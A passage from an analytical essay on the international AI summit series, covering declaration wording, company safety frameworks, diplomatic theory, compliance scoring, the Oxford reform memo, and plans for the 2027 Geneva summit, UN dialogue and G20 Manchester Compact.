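The wording probably explains part of the difference. According to RUSI, The Times reported that Washington had stipulated that the Paris statement should not mention existential risk, AI's environmental impact or the United Nations. The published statement leaves out existential risk but has passages on energy use and the UN, so if the report is right, France met one of the three conditions. India's text leaves out the UN and never uses the word "risk".

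India also joined the American supply-chain pact, Pax Silica, in the same week, which gave it something else to offer. The comparison therefore can't separate the effect of the wording from that of the pact. Both explanations, however, concern what governments wanted and don't depend on how many people a host admits.

The format still mattered in one respect. The series' loose rules let the host draft the declaration, which left India free to follow its own interests and offer a text that Washington would accept. A standing committee of governments would have given Brazil, which wanted the UN in charge, a better chance of keeping the UN in the text.

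Inviting more governments can also change an agenda without a veto. Before the UN's first dialogue on AI governance, in July 2026, organisers received more than 1,500 written submissions. Tanner and colleagues report that governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, meaning help with skills, computing and institutions. Most other groups put safety first. A host that invites every government should therefore expect less interest in frontier risk.

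### Safety frameworks with and without a summit

Anthropic published its first safety policy before the first AI summit, so companies can write such documents without a summit. The timing of other companies' policies is better evidence of whether the summits made a difference.

Of the twelve frameworks that METR counted, eight appeared in the six months around the Paris deadline. No more appeared in the next nine months, even though in that time the EU published its code of practice for AI developers and California passed a law requiring frameworks. If companies had mainly been preparing for regulation, the number should have kept rising. This is the best evidence in the series that a summit date changed what anyone did.

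Alternatively, the companies still without a framework in March 2025 may have been those that were never going to write one, so the count would have stopped at about twelve whatever the cause.

The ministers in Seoul missed the same deadline for their proposals on thresholds. A fixed date seems to help with tasks that one party can finish alone, but to do little for those that need several governments to agree.

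Deadlines also don't stop companies from weakening their promises later, as four leading companies did with their pledges to stop work on dangerous models. Commercial rivalry explains this retreat much better than the format does, because nothing about the Seoul summit changed in the meantime. A summit series with regular public reporting might have made the retreat more embarrassing, but nobody has tried that.

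### What leaders gain by meeting in person

Marcus Holmes, a political scientist, makes the most developed case for personal meetings in *Face-to-Face Diplomacy* (2018). Governments can never be sure of one another's intentions, because a hostile state can send the same reassuring letters as a friendly one. Holmes argues that people read intentions better in person, citing neuroscience that suggests we understand others partly by simulating their actions and feelings in our own brains. His cases include the meetings between Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev, the diplomacy over German reunification, the Camp David talks of 1978 and Neville Chamberlain's meetings with Hitler.

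The theory doesn't predict that leaders who meet will like each other. At Camp David, Jimmy Carter largely kept the Egyptian and Israeli leaders apart after their first sessions went badly, and they still reached an agreement. Neuroscientists disagree about how much the brain's mirroring explains, and a few famous cases can't show how often meetings help. Chamberlain's meetings with Hitler show the danger of trusting one's impression of a person.

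AI summits are a poor setting for what Holmes describes. Reagan and Gorbachev talked for hours and met repeatedly, while most leaders at an AI summit give a short speech and hold a few brief bilateral meetings. In the one well-known private encounter in Paris, J. D. Vance reportedly left a dinner as the Chinese vice-premier spoke, which made his intentions clear enough but brought nobody closer.

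A company's circumstances can also change, so a minister who correctly judges its sincerity over dinner may still be wrong about what it will do. Anthropic's executives may have been sincere in May 2024, when they signed the promise not to develop a model they could not make safe, but the company changed its policy less than two years later because its circumstances had changed.

Heads of government can also reach AI executives without a summit. Andy Burnham, Britain's prime minister, spoke to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind on the Saturday before he addressed Parliament on 30 November 2026, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). He planned to speak to OpenAI's Sam Altman within days. Private access seems to matter most for officials, who need many meetings to settle details, as they did for the Bletchley testing agreements before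 and after the summit.

### How often do G7 and G20 governments keep their promises?

The University of Toronto's G7 Research Group has the longest record on this question. After each summit it selects around twenty of the leaders' commitments, which can number several hundred. Its analysts, many of them students, then search public sources for what each member did before the next summit.

A member scores +1 for full compliance, 0 for partial compliance and −1 for failing to act or doing the opposite. The group averages these scores and converts them to a percentage by adding one and dividing by two. If five of the eight members, including the EU, comply fully, two comply partly and one does not comply, the average is (5 − 1) ÷ 8, or +0.5, which converts to 75%.

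G7 members have averaged compliance scores of roughly 75% over the decades, and G20 members about 70% in a parallel series of reports. The scores give credit for partial compliance, so 75% does not mean that governments kept three quarters of their promises. A government that did half of what it had promised on every subject would score 50% without fully keeping any promise.

The Seoul company pledges can be scored the same way. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the UN's telecommunications agency, cites a tracker in which as many companies fully complied as fell short, so the average score is zero, or 50%. That is well below the usual G7 figure, although the tracker's standards were probably stricter. The ministers might earn partial credit on the Toronto scale for their missing proposals on thresholds, because the OECD had asked the public for views.

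High compliance is also weak evidence that summits change anything. In *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996), George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued that governments often comply with treaties because they have promised little more than they would have done anyway. The Toronto reports have no comparison group of governments that wanted the same policies but never met, so they can't separate a summit's effect from the effect of existing plans.

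That argument makes the weakest part of the Seoul record look better. The companies easily published a document but struggled to keep their promise to stop, which was the clause that could have required them to give something up. If the summit had asked only for documents, the companies would have kept a larger share of their pledges, but the summit would have achieved less.

### The Oxford proposals

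In January 2025, just before the Paris summit, Velasco and colleagues proposed a more permanent structure. Their memo, from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, has five main parts:

- **Two tracks.** A core group of governments would deal with advanced AI, with the leading companies taking part, perhaps as observers. A wider group would discuss how AI can serve the public.
- **A small lasting secretariat.** A core team would stay from one summit to the next, while each host kept its own staff.
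- **A three-host steering group, or "troika".** The previous, current and next hosts would plan together.
- **Annual summits with an interim meeting.** Ministers and experts would meet in between to review the science and check progress on earlier promises.
- **Bids to host.** Core members would compete within a rotation of regions, and choose the host two years ahead.

The memo has 30 authors, not all of whom agree with every recommendation, according to a note on its first pages. Two worked at Google DeepMind, which would gain a place in the core track. Another, Henry de Zoete, had advised Britain's prime minister on AI and was the country's joint lead negotiator for Seoul, so he was partly assessing his own work. Others came from universities, or from organisations concerned with extreme AI risks, such as the Future of Life Institute and the Centre for the Governance of AI, which would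 naturally want the summits to stay on that subject. Five worked at organisations with a base in China, which is unusual for a Western policy paper. None of the listed institutions is in Africa, Latin America or India.

#### Who would be in the core group?

The paper anticipates the objection that a core group looks like a small club of rich countries deciding for everyone else. It responds that countries with fewer resources already take part in global institutions that deal with AI more broadly, and that a small group can reach agreements a large one can't.

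The problem is the list of 16 candidates, drawn up using criteria such as AI capability and jurisdiction over leading developers. The UN's scientific panel found that the United States had about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China about 15%. By that measure, the core group would be two countries. If the group should also include governments that regulate AI or live with its effects, it is hard to see why Spain and Italy qualify and Brazil and Kenya don't.

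Only core members could host, which makes this worse. Switzerland isn't on the list, so it could not have hosted the 2027 summit, even though the memo recommends neutral venues. Hosting would rotate between regions, but Africa and Latin America would have no candidate.

Hickok and colleagues propose nearly the opposite of two tracks. They want governments, companies and civil society to deliberate together in "mingled tracks", because they think the summits went wrong by separating decision-makers from everyone else. The two-track memo recommends concentrating political declarations in the core track, which would leave most of the 89 countries that endorsed the New Delhi text without a say in the main document.

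Even a well-chosen core group might not achieve much, because the United States would have to be in it, and an administration that rejects global governance of AI could hold back 16 governments as easily as 90. The Évian summit suggests this. Having two tracks would protect the time for frontier AI, which the Paris organisers reduced, but it would not determine what governments agreed to do with that time.

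#### The less glamorous parts

The case for the secretariat and the interim meetings is stronger because they don't require agreement about policy. A small team could publish a list of promises with dates and ask each signatory what it had done. The nuclear summits got written reports from almost every government this way. The memo rejected a fully independent secretariat for now because it would be expensive and less flexible. It also noted that placing the secretariat in an existing body can create distrust. China, for example, isn't a member of the OECD.

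The first memo acknowledged that political will is a bigger problem than structure. The July 2026 update by Velasco and colleagues, ten of whose 14 authors had also worked on the first memo, supports that view, because the series still had no lasting secretariat a year and a half later. The update again calls for two tracks, a more durable secretariat and technical meetings, so that larger crowds don't displace work on frontier AI.

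### What Switzerland has decided

The Geneva summit will take place on 21 and 22 June 2027 at Palexpo, the city's exhibition centre. *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026), from the Swiss communications office BAKOM, lists two priorities: AI as a source of prosperity for all, and its trustworthy, responsible and safe use. These priorities are broad enough to fit nearly any outcome. Fabiola Gianotti, who led the physics laboratory CERN from 2016 to 2025, is coordinating the preparations as the government's delegate. The department for the environment, transport, energy and communications leads the work with the foreign and economic ministries, according to the Swiss Federal Council's *Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026).

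Switzerland has its own interests, like every host before it. The summit is expected to strengthen the country's position in digital policy, according to an official statement in ThePrint's *Geneva selected to host the 2027 AI summit to protect fundamental rights* (2026). La Télé's *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026) reports that Albert Rösti, the minister in charge, has said that Switzerland will press for everyone, including developing countries, to take part in AI, and that governance must be practical.

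The 2027 Geneva summit will probably be more modest than New Delhi's. Netzwoche's *Bundesrat Albert Rösti und Digitalswitzerland machen die Schweiz fit für den KI-Gipfel* (2026) reported that Rösti was convinced it would succeed despite a rather small budget. Contributors to a consultation described in ICT4Peace's *Geneva 2027 AI Summit Roadmap GenAI Zurich Checkpoint Report* (2026) thought Switzerland's advantage lay in being a trusted convener and in practical governance, and they wanted tools that would remain useful after the summit.

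Some of these plans resemble the Oxford proposals. Switzerland will hold preparatory events, the "Road to Geneva", but these are open consultations, not working meetings of a core group. The summit will run alongside the UN's AI for Good summit and PAIRS, a research symposium on public participation in AI, according to the Social Science Research Council's *Geneva AI Summit 2027*. That should make the trip more worthwhile for small delegations and campaigners, though Geneva is expensive. Hickok and colleagues fear that fewer people from poorer countries will attend than in New Delhi.

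Cooperation between hosts is less settled. Swissinfo (2026) reported that President Guy Parmelin looked forward to working with the United Arab Emirates, the host for 2028. Hickok and colleagues write that the Emirates had announced it would also co-host in 2027, but that nobody had confirmed this. The Swiss announcements of August 2026 name no co-host and contain no request for governments or companies to report on earlier pledges. Switzerland could still add such a request with little effort.

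### New York and Manchester

Geneva will have competition. Two other meetings on AI governance, with different memberships, will take place within seven months.

| Meeting | Date | Who takes part | What the organisers plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance, New York | May 2027 | All UN members, with companies, researchers and civil society | A second discussion, informed by the UN scientific panel's next report |
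| Geneva AI Summit | 21–22 June 2027 | Switzerland's guests | Partnerships, initiatives and joint approaches |
| G20 summit, Manchester | November 2027 | 19 countries, the EU and the African Union | A "Manchester Compact" on AI |

#### The UN dialogue

The first session of the UN dialogue met at Palexpo on 6 and 7 July 2026. Tanner and colleagues say all 193 member states had a seat, while La Télé counted people from more than 170 countries. In a later Brookings discussion, some participants saw the dialogue as the first real chance for governments of poorer countries to shape AI governance, while others found it abstract.

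The dialogue has less political weight than the summits. The United States sent a White House adviser to speak, whereas it had sent its vice-president to the Paris summit. The General Assembly has mandated only one more session, in New York, although the scientific panel has a three-year term. The panel's chairs chose not to recommend policies, which protects the panel's independence but leaves governments to work out the policy implications themselves.

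China and the United States are building groups of their own. At a conference in Shanghai in July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement to establish a World AI Cooperation Organization, which China had proposed. In June, 34 countries joined the United States in a statement favouring a pro-growth approach to AI.

#### The Manchester Compact

Burnham wants to use Britain's G20 presidency to broker a global agreement on AI. *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in September 2026 he presented Britain as an honest broker for the deal. He named the proposed deal and gave more detail on 30 November, days after a cyberattack on Britain's work and pensions ministry that he thought AI tools had probably enabled.

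The compact would have four guardrails:

1. AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
2. Developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents.
3. Independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks.
4. The public can be confident that AI is a force for good and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

Governments could turn the second and third into promises that outsiders can check, such as a time limit for reporting an incident or a right of access for testers. Nobody yet knows how to guarantee the first. Britain's AI Security Institute wrote to Burnham that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). The institute is to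 publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami.

The G20 has some advantages over the Oxford list as a core group. Its membership is settled and includes the United States, China, Brazil, Mexico, Argentina, South Africa and the African Union. It already works with a troika of hosts. But it normally decides by consensus, and a host can't choose members who will agree to a particular text. In 2025 the United States boycotted the G20 summit in Johannesburg, and other members issued a declaration without it. A compact on AI would have little value without the United States, where most of the leading companies are based.

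Britain has tied its plans for a dedicated AI law to this negotiation. The government will seek international agreement first, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). Parliament could pass such a law alone, and the summits' record is much better on tasks of that kind than on joint agreements. Barker (2026), in *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?*, thinks the timetable could shift dramatically, judging by Burnham's first four months in office. If the timetable holds, South Korea will take over the G20 presidency after Manchester, so the two hosts of the Seoul summit could each check in turn what the compact's signatories had done.
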